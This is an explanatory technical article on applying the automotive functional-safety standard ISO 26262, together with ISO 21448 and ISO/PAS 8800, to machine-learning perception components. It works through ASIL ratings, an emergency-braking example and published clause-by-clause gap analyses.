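# Deriving Safety Requirements for Systems with Machine-Learning Components from ISO 26262

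## What ISO 26262 requires and what a learned component changes

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, the part of their safety that depends on electrical and electronic systems working correctly. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in 2011 and the current one in 2018. The standard adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics in industry, and applies to series-production vehicles other than mopeds. It sets out how a manufacturer should foresee the harm that malfunctions could cause, such as a failed sensor, a flipped bit in memory or a programming mistake, and reduce the risk to a reasonable level.

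Manufacturers now also build components with machine learning. Such a component learns to recognise pedestrians from many labelled images instead of following rules that a person wrote. It can miss a pedestrian on a dark road even when its hardware works and its code has no mistakes. ISO 26262 does not cover this kind of error well. Two later documents, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, address parts of it.

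### The lifecycle, followed through one function

An automatic emergency braking system, for example, monitors the road ahead with a camera and a radar, uses software to estimate whether a collision is close, and applies the brakes if the driver does not react. Under ISO 26262, the engineers first write an item definition. The item is the vehicle-level function together with the systems that carry it out, which here are the two sensors, the computer that processes their data, and the link to the brakes. The definition records the speeds at which the function operates, the other systems it depends on, and what the driver must still do.

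The next step is the hazard analysis and risk assessment. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes a hazard as a system event or state that can cause a crash, such as following another vehicle too closely. The development team lists the ways the function could malfunction and pairs each with the driving situations in which it could happen. For emergency braking, the two obvious malfunctions are braking unnecessarily and failing to brake when needed.

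The team then gives each pairing three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how common the driving situation is; E2 means less than 1% of operating time, E3 between 1% and 10%, and E4 more than 10%. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures how well the driver or the other people at risk could still avoid the harm; C3 means fewer than nine in ten would manage it. The team assumes that the malfunction happens, so none of the ratings covers its likelihood.

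A table in the standard turns the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (lowest) to D (highest). Adding the three class numbers gives the same result as the table. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower, or a zero in any class, gives QM ("quality management"), which means the manufacturer's ordinary quality process is enough. Here are some plausible ratings for emergency braking, with a driverless vehicle added for comparison.

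| Malfunction and situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking for no reason on a motorway, with a truck close behind | S3 | E3 | C3 | C |
| No braking for a pedestrian who steps out; a driver is at the wheel | S3 | E2 | C2 | A |
| No braking for a pedestrian in city traffic; the vehicle has no driver | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |

A real team would have to defend each class with traffic and accident data, and two competent teams could easily differ by one class. The second and third rows still show that an ASIL belongs to a hazard in its situation, so nobody can determine a pedestrian detector's ASIL from the detector alone. The camera, the detector and the missing brake command may be identical in both vehicles. But in the first vehicle the driver should be braking anyway and the function is a backup for rare emergencies, while the second vehicle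 depends on it constantly.

For each hazard with an ASIL, the team writes a safety goal, which is a top-level requirement on the item. The goal for the first row might be that the function shall not brake hard unless a collision is imminent, at ASIL C. The team then refines this goal in steps. A functional safety requirement states what has to happen without naming the technology, for example that two independent sources must report an obstacle before the car brakes hard. A technical safety requirement assigns this behavior to specific parts, for example that the brake controller must reject any request for hard braking without a radar confirmation less than 100 milliseconds old. The team refines this further into hardware requirements (the memory that holds the request must detect bit errors) and software requirements (how the controller's code compares the two time stamps). Each requirement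 inherits the ASIL of the safety goal it is derived from.

The work then follows the V model, a V-shaped diagram of development. Engineers check each refinement on the left side against the level above it. They then move up the right side, testing the finished software units, the assembled parts and finally the whole item, each against the level of design opposite. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 4* covers the system-level steps, from the technical safety requirements through integration and testing to safety validation. The documents from these steps are used in a safety case, an argument that links the hazards, the goals, the chain of requirements and the test results. An assessor should be able to trace a line of code to the hazard it helps to prevent.

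### Numbers for hardware, rigour for software

ISO 26262 treats two kinds of fault differently. Random hardware faults come from wear, heat, manufacturing flaws and radiation. Nobody can predict when a particular chip will fail, but a large population of the same chip fails at a fairly steady rate, which engineers estimate from field returns and reliability handbooks. The standard can therefore limit how often random hardware failures should violate a safety goal. The rate should be below 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation at ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ at ASIL B and C, while ASIL A has no limit. If a million cars each run 400 hours a year, the ASIL D limit allows about four such violations a year across the fleet. At ASIL D, single faults that violate a safety goal without a safety mechanism stopping them may also make up at most 1% of the failure rate of the safety-related hardware.

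Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) repeats IEC 61508's definition of a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the like can remove. Every copy of the program carries the same fault, and the same inputs in the same state trigger it in every car, regardless of the car's age. A population of identical copies therefore doesn't give a failure rate the way a population of chips does. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour by driving would take hundreds of millions of hours, and the engineers would have to start again after every change to the code.

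The standard regulates how people develop software. Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods in Part 6, which covers software, including coding guidelines, ways of deriving test cases, measures of how much of the code the tests exercise, and techniques for detecting and handling errors while the software runs. How strongly the standard recommends a method depends on the ASIL. Some methods prevent faults, some find faults so that engineers can fix them, and some keep a remaining fault from becoming a failure. Salay and Czarnecki state the underlying principle that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. This is an assumption, since Part 6 does not require developers to measure how often the finished software fails.

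A learned component's errors resemble both systematic faults and random hardware failures, which ISO 26262 treats differently. Given the same image, the same network produces, for practical purposes, the same output, so a missed pedestrian is deterministic in the way that a software bug is. But the network's errors are scattered over a space of possible images too large to list, so as the car drives through a varied world they occur at a rate, like hardware failures. Engineers can measure that rate, and for any realistic perception task it is above zero. The measured rate holds only for the mix of weather, roads and people in which they measured it. A chip's failure rate also depends on its surroundings, mostly on temperature, but engineers can describe that dependence far better than how a detector's errors depend on the scene.

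### How a learned component comes about, and why it errs with nothing broken

Most perception components are built by supervised learning, which means learning from examples with known answers. For a pedestrian detector, people collect images, and annotators draw a labeled box around each pedestrian. Developers then choose the kind of model, usually a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program runs images through the network, compares the output with the labels, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times. The network is then installed in the car with its final weights.

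Developers divide the data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the network's weights, and the validation set to compare versions of the network and choose settings, such as the confidence score above which an output counts as a pedestrian. They keep the test set out of all these decisions so that it gives a fair estimate of performance on unfamiliar images. In safety engineering, "validation" means checking that a system is fit for its intended purpose, which is a much larger job than picking the best of several networks, and people regularly confuse the two senses in meetings and documents.

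The National Academies' consensus report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists reasons why such a component errs. The signal may be ambiguous to any observer, as with a distant figure in rain. The other reasons concern how the component learns. The training data may leave out part of the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the system is meant to operate in. Training lowers the average error partly by allowing more mistakes on rare cases in exchange for fewer on common ones. The network may also learn a coincidence in the data, as when a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. Annotators also make mistakes, and a missing or misplaced bounding box can degrade the network's performance.

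A learned component may also face distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and what the component meets in use. The car may enter a region that the data covered poorly. The developers may have trained on simulated images, which differ from real ones, often because nobody can safely film the dangerous cases. Or the same situations may occur in different proportions, so a case that was rare in the data becomes common on the road and its higher error rate raises the overall error rate. The report concludes that "perception systems built with ML will never be perfect" and that the design of the surrounding system must allow for this.

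A missed pedestrian counts as a systematic fault, since it has a definite cause and a change to the design, such as retraining on better data, may remove it. But Part 6 does not fully deal with such faults in a learned component. Retraining changes weights throughout the network and can produce new misses elsewhere, and a reviewer has no faulty line to find. A more basic problem is that a fault is a departure from what the specification requires, and a pedestrian detector has no full specification. Salay and Czarnecki argue that people can only partly capture a category like "pedestrian" in rules and also need examples. The training set cannot replace the missing specification, because a specification covers every case to which its terms apply, while the training set covers finitely many cases and nobody can guarantee that they represent the rest.

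The standards use separate terms for harm that occurs although nothing has broken. A functional insufficiency is a limit of specification or performance that can cause such harm. A triggering condition is a circumstance in the world, such as low sun, that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour.

Recall and precision measure how often a detector errs. Recall is the share of real objects that it detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. In an example with invented numbers, a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians and the developers try two confidence thresholds.

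| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected | 960 | 900 |
| Pedestrians missed | 40 | 100 |
| False detections | 240 | 100 |
| Recall | 960 / 1,000 = 96% | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
| Precision | 960 / 1,200 = 80% | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |

The network is the same in both columns. Raising its threshold reduces false detections but makes it miss more pedestrians. In emergency braking, these errors lead to different hazards. A missed pedestrian can mean no braking, while a false detection can cause unnecessary braking on the motorway. Changing the threshold, which a machine-learning team might do to get the best overall score, therefore shifts risk from one safety goal to another.

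The percentages also leave out most of what a safety engineer needs. Forty misses might mean the detector missed forty people, or one person in forty consecutive video frames. A miss at 150 metres may do no harm if the detector finds the person at 120 metres. Neither measure is a rate per hour of driving, so comparing 96% recall with a target like 10⁻⁸ per hour takes a good deal of further work.

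### What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is titled "Safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It covers functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, and it applies where safety depends on the system correctly perceiving its surroundings through sensors and processing, as in emergency braking. It works mostly at the level of the vehicle and its scenarios. Salay and Czarnecki noted in 2018, while the standard was still in development, that it had no counterpart to Part 6 of ISO 26262, which sets requirements for developing the software itself.

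ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It addresses the internal workings of the AI-based part. ISO uses a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) when an industry needs a document sooner than a full International Standard would be ready. For malfunctions, ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends clauses of ISO 26262. For functional insufficiencies, it extends ISO 21448 with a model of how errors arise inside an AI system and a method for deriving safety requirements from that model. It also has clauses on data sets, verification and validation, safety analysis, and monitoring cars on the road, and an annex that compares ISO 26262 with the needs of machine learning.

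ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards, so an engineer cannot begin with it. It does not go into the details of any particular method, including deep neural networks, which most camera-based detectors use. Because applications vary so much and the technology changes so fast, it also gives no detailed list of what the product or process must achieve. It offers principles from which each project builds its own argument, so an assessor has to rely more on judgment and less on a checklist than under Part 6.

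Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, set out which document applies where. ISO/PAS 8800 distinguishes the AI system (the element that provides the AI-based function), its AI components, and the AI model (the construct that makes the inferences, such as a trained network). Their division for emergency braking is as follows.

| Part | In emergency braking | What applies |
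|---|---|---|
| Item | The whole braking function | ISO 26262 for malfunctions, ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies |
| AI system | The pedestrian detection element | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Conventional pre-processing part | Code that corrects lens distortion and resizes the image | ISO 26262, even though it sits inside the AI system |
| AI model | The trained network | ISO/PAS 8800 |

Not every learned component needs all three documents. Skoglund and colleagues worked on a network that estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. It uses no complex sensors such as cameras or radar, so ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 were enough. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise performance. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to that unit, but ISO 21448 does not.

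The third row of the table deserves some suspicion. A resizing routine can meet its own specification and still cause trouble if the training images went through a slightly different routine. Assessing the code under ISO 26262 will reveal nothing wrong, and assessing the network on its own test set may not either. Catching the problem takes a requirement that the resizing routine match the one used for training, and the division of labour does not clearly make anyone responsible for that requirement.

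ISO 26262 also assumes that each part of a system can meet the requirements engineers pass down to it. With an AI system, that assumption may fail because suitable data is lacking, the model generalises badly to new conditions, or nobody can produce enough evidence. Skoglund and colleagues describe the lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 as a loop for this reason. If the pedestrian detector cannot meet the braking function's requirements, the engineers go back and change the function by restricting the conditions in which it operates, adding a different kind of sensor, or building in redundancy.

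### The standards in late 2026

All three documents remain in force, and ISO is revising two of them. For software, the current text is still ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2024. ISO is preparing a third edition of the series. On 14 October 2026 it opened twelve-week ballots on drafts of the hardware part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5*, and the part on supporting processes, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*. It sent the guidelines in Part 10 to its members the same day. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a forecast from a certification company, named artificial intelligence among the topics for the new edition and predicted publication no earlier than 2027. Like the current edition, the drafts of Parts 5 and 8 cover malfunctioning behaviour and exclude nominal performance,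 so they do not cover a detector that misses a pedestrian without malfunctioning.

ISO moved ISO/PAS 8800 to the revision stage on 10 February 2026. On 16 March the committee abandoned a proposed second part of the specification, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (stage code 00.98). On 7 October ISO registered two projects for full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is to cover definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is to cover general requirements and the AI safety lifecycle. Later parts are to give more detailed requirements for methods such as machine learning. The committee appears to have dropped the interim format in favour of a full standard. Registration is an early step, so engineers will probably be working from the 2024 text for some years. ISO also began two supporting reports on 2 June 2026, one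 on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases and the other titled *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

Outside the car industry, ISO and IEC are preparing ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification with the same title and subject as TR 5469. Part 1 will contain requirements, and DIN, the German standards institute, describes it in the project entry for *Artificial intelligence* as a companion to existing functional-safety standards. The comment period on the committee draft of the worked examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026. For a vehicle project in December 2026, TS 22440 is background reading, and the documents to work from are ISO 26262 (2018), ISO 21448 (2022) and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024).

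## Comparing the standard with a learned component, clause by clause

ISO's committee wrote Part 6 of ISO 26262 with programmed code in mind. Before engineers write requirements for a pedestrian detector, they have to work out which of Part 6's clauses still make sense for a trained network. They do this with a gap analysis, a clause-by-clause check of which requirements apply to the learned component, which need changing and which are missing. The safety case can cite the resulting list, and an assessor can dispute it line by line. Salay and Czarnecki published such an analysis of Part 6 in 2018 for components built by supervised learning. A project team can reuse their procedure even where it disagrees with their conclusions.

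### The procedure, followed through one clause

Salay and Czarnecki discuss each requirement of Part 6 that machine learning affects and leave the rest unchanged. They restate the requirement, work out what it would mean for a trained model, judge how far it applies, and amend the wording where it applies only in part. They then add requirements for machine-learning steps that Part 6 omits, such as collecting data.

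For example, requirement 9.4.5, on test coverage, obliges developers to measure how many of the unit's requirements and how much of its code the tests exercise. If the code coverage is too low, they must add tests or give a rationale. The standard lists three measures of code coverage. Statement coverage is the share of program statements that the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of possible paths out of decision points that the tests take. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

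The code that runs a typical neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic, so processing a single photograph of an empty car park executes nearly all of it. Developers could correctly report close to full statement coverage after one test, but the figure would be worthless as evidence because what the network does depends on its weights.

The clause's purpose still applies, though, which is to ensure that the tests are complete and the unit has no unintended functions. Salay and Czarnecki therefore look for other measures. Branch coverage and MC/DC work directly for a decision tree, which reaches its output through a chain of simple questions. For deep networks, researchers have proposed an adapted MC/DC and neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates. The amended requirement, 9.4.5ML, adds that any test cases created to raise coverage must comply with the data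 set requirements. Otherwise, a developer could raise neuron coverage with images that a camera on a road would never record.

All of these judgments depend on Salay and Czarnecki's assumption that people design the system as a set of components with defined functions and use machine learning only to implement individual components. They exclude end-to-end learning, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering commands. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) had already advised against using it under the standard. An end-to-end network has no units in the sense of Part 6. Parts of it may seem to have separate functions, but retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them arbitrarily, so a unit test would have no stable part to test.

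### The two obstacles

Most of the trouble comes from two properties of learned components, which Salay and Czarnecki call obstacles. One, the lack of a complete specification, undermines the left side of the V model, where engineers verify each refinement against the level above it. Spanfelner and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that such verification assumes a specification that covers every case, and nobody can write one for "pedestrian". Training does not replace the missing check, because it fits the model to the training set as closely as the model and the learning algorithm allow. Good results on that set therefore only confirm that the training worked.

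The other obstacle is the lack of interpretability. A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it gets from input to output. In a Bayesian network for weather forecasting, the nodes stand for things like temperature and type of precipitation, and a meteorologist can check whether the links between them make sense. The weights in a pedestrian detector don't stand for recognizable things like these, so reviewers cannot do a walk-through (stepping through the logic together) or an inspection (a more formal review of the same material). Automated analysis is also harder, because someone has to understand the implementation to interpret the results.

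The two obstacles are separate. If the detector were interpretable, a reviewer could find bad logic in it even without a specification, because people already know what pedestrians look like.

Researchers have built many tools to explain the output of uninterpretable models. As a basis for assurance in a safety case, Salay and Czarnecki accept only introspective explanations, which describe the reasoning the model actually used. They exclude justifications, which a system has learned to write in the way a person might defend the answer. A justification might mention legs and a torso when the network had in fact reacted to the kerb.

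### How much of the standard survives

Salay and Czarnecki also estimate how much of Part 6 each obstacle disables. They take a set M of methods, such as all the testing methods, and calculate an impact score for each ASIL *a*:

S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a), summing over every method m in M

R(m, a) is the strength of the recommendation. It is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method at that ASIL (++ in its tables), 1 if it recommends the method (+), and 0 if it makes no recommendation (o). C(m) is 1 if developers can still use the method under the condition being examined, such as having no specification, and 0 if they cannot. The score is the weighted share of recommended methods that remain usable.

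Their Appendix A reproduces the ratings in one of the standard's tables, on handling errors while the software runs.

| Mechanism | A | B | C | D | Weight at ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery (for example, repeating a computation) | + | + | + | + | 1 |
| Graceful degradation (giving priority to the functions that matter for safety) | + | + | ++ | ++ | 2 |
| Independent parallel redundancy (different software in each path) | o | o | + | ++ | 2 |
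| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + | 1 |

The weights at ASIL D add up to 6. Salay and Czarnecki judge all four mechanisms usable with learned components, so the score is 6/6 = 1. But parallel redundancy needs paths that really differ, which for learned components means different kinds of model or different training data. Suppose a team has two similar networks trained on the same images and concludes that it cannot claim redundancy. C becomes 0 for that row, which lowers the score more at higher ASILs. The score falls to (1 + 2 + 0 + 1)/6 = 0.67 at ASIL D and to 4/5 = 0.80 at ASIL C. It stays at 3/3 = 1 at ASIL A and B, because the standard does not recommend redundancy there.

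Salay and Czarnecki calculated the score separately for verification methods (reviews and analyses of the design and code) and testing methods (running the software). They did this for each obstacle and averaged over the four ASILs.

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but the model is interpretable | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification exists, but the model is not interpretable | 0.26 | 0.97 |

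The standard deviation across the ASILs is at most 0.03, so the averages represent each level well. Losing the specification removes about half of both the verification and the testing methods. Losing interpretability removes three quarters of the verification methods but almost none of the testing methods, since most tests need only inputs and outputs.

Neither row describes a camera-based pedestrian detector, which has both problems, but the table still sets limits for that case. A method that fails under one problem also fails under both, so at most 0.26 of verification and 0.52 of testing can remain. If we assume that a method that works under each problem alone also works under both, at least 0.49 of testing remains (0.52 + 0.97 − 1). The same calculation for verification gives a negative number, so its lower limit is zero. An ordinary deep network thus keeps about half of the standard's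 testing and at most about a quarter of its verification.

These figures are rough, partly because C(m) has no middle value for a method that works after adaptation. The weights also come from a committee's view of programmed software, so a highly recommended method may find few of the faults that networks have. The score is a useful estimate of how much an engineer will have to replace, but it does not measure how safe the component will be.

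### What became of the clauses

Salay and Czarnecki amended three requirements and wrote twelve new ones. The table below gives a selection, using the clause numbers of the 2011 edition.

| Requirement | Subject | Outcome for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| 9.4.6 | Test environment | Carries over: it must match the target environment as closely as possible |
| 6.4.1ML | Software safety requirements | Amended: they consist of the strongest possible partial specification plus data set requirements |
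| 6.4.8ML | Verification of those requirements | Amended: they must also cover the input domain adequately |
| 9.4.5ML | Test coverage | Amended: added test cases must comply with the data set requirements |
| 8.4.4 | Design principles for source code | Fails: the principles concern pointers, variables and the like |
| MLIN1 | Decision to use machine learning | New: program the function if conventional software can acceptably implement it |
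| MLDS1 | Data collection | New: collect a data set for training, validation and testing |
| MLDS2 | Data verification | New: check the data set against its requirements |
| MLDS3 | Data uncertainty | New: analyse and quantify the uncertainty in the data set |
| MLFS1 | Features | New: show that every feature the model uses is causally related to the output |
| MLTR1 | Training procedure | New: assess whether the training procedure is adequate |
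| MLTE1 | Test results | New: establish why each test passed or failed |

The amendment to 6.4.1 changes the most, replacing the complete specification with two documents. The first, a partial specification, is a formal constraint that every input and output must satisfy, but it does not determine the output for every input. The second, the data set requirements, states what the training, validation and test data must contain. Because both leave some cases unspecified, 6.4.8ML adds a check that together they cover the input domain well enough.

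Requirement 6.4.1 applies only to functions whose failure could violate a higher-level safety requirement. In Salay and Czarnecki's example, a detector outputs a box around each object and a label for it, and only the box matters for safety. They conclude that the labelling does not need the same rigour. That may be too generous for many networks. These networks compute both outputs largely from the same weights, so retraining to improve the labels can also move the boxes. A team that wants to use this exemption should first show that the two outputs don't affect each other.

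Requirement 8.4.4 lists ten principles for source code, including no recursion, limited use of pointers and no reuse of variable names. Most have no counterpart in a trained model. Their goals, such as simplicity, readability and robustness, still make sense, but in 2018 the field had no accepted design principles for achieving them in a learned component. Salay and colleagues had suggested stating each rule by its purpose, for example by requiring "accepted clarity increasing techniques" instead of banning the reuse of variable names. This would also allow programming styles that the current rules fit badly. The disadvantage is that somebody has to decide which techniques count as accepted.

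The new requirements follow the steps of machine learning. MLDS3 covers two kinds of uncertainty: noise in the sensor readings, and missing knowledge, such as how the training data differs from the test data. MLTR1 requires an analysis of four matters:

- differences between the training and operating environments, such as a camera mounted at another angle on the production car
- how the developers handle distribution shift
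- whether the loss function, the formula that scores errors during training, reflects safety
- whether the developers have done enough to stop the model from memorising incidental details of its training data

Current methods cannot fully meet some of the new requirements. MLFS1 rules out a feature such as the average pixel value of an image, even if it correlates with the presence of pedestrians. When people have chosen the features, an expert can review each one. A deep network forms its own features, and LIME, the tool Salay and Czarnecki mention, estimates which parts of the input contributed to a single prediction. An engineer could check several hundred predictions this way and still not have shown that *all* the features are causal.

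MLTE1 has a similar difficulty. A network may pass a test because it reacted to a zebra crossing rather than to the person on it. Salay and Czarnecki count a pass for the wrong reason as unintended functionality, but detecting it requires some of the interpretability that the network lacks. The safety case for a deep network will probably have to claim only partial compliance with both requirements.

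The list is also useful when a test fails. Salay and Czarnecki rewrote it as questions in the order of the lifecycle. The early questions are whether conventional software could do the job, whether there is prior knowledge that a partial specification could express, and what data is missing and how to describe it. Later questions cover the type of model, its features, the training procedure and its settings. An engineer who follows this order considers whether the requirements were wrong before tuning the network.

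### How other analyses reached their results

Salay and colleagues had made a coarser assessment in 2017. They sorted the 34 techniques that Part 6 lists for software units into those that developers can use directly, those they can use after adaptation, and those that do not apply. About 40% did not apply, mostly because they concern code. The 2017 paper counts 75 techniques in Part 6 as a whole, while the 2018 analysis counts 83. The earlier paper seems to have left out the eight coding guidelines, which would explain the difference.

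The 2017 paper also covers Part 3 of the standard, where hazard analysis takes place. It recommends a broader definition of "hazard", because a driver who overestimates an assistance function may stop paying attention even though nothing has malfunctioned. According to the paper, a learned component can have faults that programmed software does not, such as a flaw in the training set, but they all lead to the same kind of failure, a wrong output for some input. The existing methods for analysing failures therefore still apply.

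Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018), in *Automotive safety and machine learning*, asked two functional safety experts about the 2017 findings. The study covered only the methods that the standard highly recommends for ASIL D, seven of which needed adaptation. The experts answered in writing and then gave interviews of 48 and 30 minutes. Both advised placing requirements on the training process and the network's architecture, measuring how strongly small changes in the input affect the output, and designing tests that detect when the model is uncertain or outside its training domain. Existing tools can report a network's branch coverage, but the experts considered it irrelevant, which fits the example of the empty car park. Their agreement is weak confirmation, because there were only two of them and both had Salay and colleagues' comments in front of them when they answered.

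Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, object to starting at Part 6, the software phase, because the system architects have already chosen the sensors and computers by then. The machine-learning engineers may then discover that they need to run two different networks side by side on hardware that can run only one. Radlak and colleagues therefore assign machine-learning tasks to the standard's work products (the documents and other results that each phase must deliver), from the item definition in Part 3 through Parts 4 and 6. They also recommend adapting Part 7, on operation, and Part 8, on supporting processes.

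Radlak and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a lane-keeping system for dry motorways in daylight. In one entry, the system-level safety analysis shows that two supposedly diverse networks have similar architectures and the same training data. In another, a road test shows that the driver can switch the function on in the rain. An analysis of each network against its own requirements could miss both problems. They call their proposal preliminary and have not tried the whole scheme on a real product. That would mean collecting a data set and building a system from the requirements down, which they consider too much for any one manufacturer.

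They also criticise the earlier counts of usable techniques for not measuring how well those techniques catch the failures of learned components, but the impact score does not measure this either.

Iyenghar, Gracic and Pawelke (2024) focus on testing and on ASIL A and B. They add three phases to the lifecycle, which are data preparation, model training and deployment. For each phase, they list the properties its output should have, such as robustness and interpretability, and the test methods for checking them. According to Iyenghar's summary in the Safety-Critical Systems Club newsletter (2025), the test methods come from ISO/PAS 8800 and an ISO/IEC guide to testing AI-based systems, and the sources and properties were chosen by expert judgment.

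Each method also receives a rigour level, R1 or R2, on a scale inspired by IEC 61508. In IEC 61508, R1 means checking a property with few or no objective acceptance criteria, and R2 means checking it against objective criteria, such as a coverage target. IEC 61508 also defines R3, which requires systematic reasoning such as a formal proof. Developers can rarely provide such reasoning for a large network, which may be partly why the framework stops at ASIL B. Iyenghar names higher ASILs as future work.

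| Analysis | Method | Scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salay and colleagues, 2017 | Sorting techniques by applicability | Hazard analysis in Part 3 and software techniques in Part 6 | About 40% of unit-level techniques do not apply; five areas need changes |
| Salay and Czarnecki, 2018 | Assessing and rewriting requirements one by one | Part 6, supervised learning | Three amended and twelve new requirements |
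| Henriksson and colleagues, 2018 | Written answers and interviews, two experts | Methods for ASIL D | Adaptations for seven methods; three recommendations |
| Radlak and colleagues, 2020 | Assigning machine-learning tasks to work products | Mainly Parts 3, 4 and 6 | A mapping with a lane-keeping example; not validated |
| Iyenghar and colleagues, 2024 | Rating test methods by rigour | ASIL A and B | Three new lifecycle phases with recommended methods |

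*Bridging the Gap between ISO 26262 and Machine Learning* (Serna, Diemert and colleagues, 2020) starts instead from the machine-learning literature, collecting techniques and placing them on the phases of the V model. The survey is more useful once a team knows its gaps and needs methods to fill them.

The analyses disagree on some methods, which shows how much their verdicts depend on interpretation. In a back-to-back comparison test, developers run the same inputs through a design model and the code produced from it, then compare the outputs. Salay and Czarnecki reject this test as not applicable. Henriksson and colleagues list it among the methods to adapt, and Radlak and colleagues call it important for comparing the trained network with the version that runs in the car. In their lane-keeping example, the developers train the model in Python and write the runtime version in C++. Developers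 also often reduce the precision of a network's weights so that it fits the car's computer. Either step can change the outputs, so Radlak and colleagues seem to be right. A team that followed Salay and Czarnecki's 2018 verdict would drop an effective test that takes little effort.

### Using the 2018 list today

Salay and Czarnecki based their list on the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, and the 2018 edition changed some clauses. Clause 9 of Part 6, for example, was "Software unit testing" and is now "Software unit verification". When reusing the list, it is therefore safer to match requirements by subject than by number. The impact scores also come from the 2011 tables, so a team citing a score should recalculate it from the current ones.

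The analysis covers only software clauses, and in the architecture clause it considers only fault tolerance. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes supporting requirements outside Part 6 that also affect software, including change management, confidence in software tools, and the assessment of pre-existing software. Many teams build a detector by fine-tuning a network that someone else trained on general images. An analysis of Part 6 alone will not cover whether that network counts as pre-existing software or what its supplier must document.

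The restriction to individual components also matters more now than in 2018, because several developers have adopted end-to-end networks for driving, which the list does not cover.

ISO/PAS 8800 has since addressed many of the gaps. The comparison below uses the clause titles in the text ISO published in December 2024.

| Gap identified in 2018 | Where ISO/PAS 8800 addresses it |
|---|---|
| No complete specification (6.4.1ML) | Clause 9, on deriving AI safety requirements, with 9.5.3 on defining the input space |
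| Collecting and checking data (MLDS1, MLDS2) | Clause 11.4, on the dataset life cycle |
| Uncertainty (MLDS3) | Clause 9.5.2, on requirements to manage uncertainty |
| Test methods for a learned component (9.4.3) | Clause 12.5.3, on testing the AI component |
| Distribution shift (MLTR1) | Clauses 14.7 and 14.8, on field data and retraining |
| Whether to use machine learning at all (MLIN1) | No heading of its own; clause 10 concerns the choice of AI technology |
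| Interpretability (MLTE1) | No heading of its own in clauses 6 to 14 |

The treatment of data has advanced the most. Salay and Czarnecki's three data requirements are to collect data, check it and quantify its uncertainty. ISO/PAS 8800 has separate steps for analysing the safety of a data set, developing its requirements, designing it, implementing it, verifying and validating it, and maintaining it. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies this approach, deriving data set requirements from the AI safety requirements with a trace between the two. It also describes the unsolved practical problem of keeping the safety evaluation up to date when data sets for automated driving have to change quickly.

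Clause 9 gives developers more sources for safety requirements than 6.4.1ML did. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), these sources include the definition of the input space, safety analyses and insufficiencies found during operation. A pattern of misses on the road can therefore lead to a new requirement. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, applies the phases to an object detector as a worked example.

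### Whether ISO/PAS 8800 should link methods to ASILs

One gap from Part 6 remains open. CARIAD's *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), from Volkswagen's software company, criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for not defining how an AI system should reach a given ASIL. Iyenghar and colleagues had made the same criticism of the draft. The two criticisms are not fully independent, since Gracic and Pawelke both work at CARIAD. Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from a developer of self-driving trucks, similarly objects that safety standards call for systematic assurance of machine learning without prescribing specific techniques.

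The complaint describes ISO/PAS 8800 accurately. A programmer with an ASIL B requirement can look up in the tables of ISO 26262 Part 6 which methods are highly recommended at that level, but a machine-learning engineer with the same requirement has no such table. If a carmaker and its supplier disagree about how much testing ASIL B requires for a network, ISO/PAS 8800 gives them no rule for settling it.

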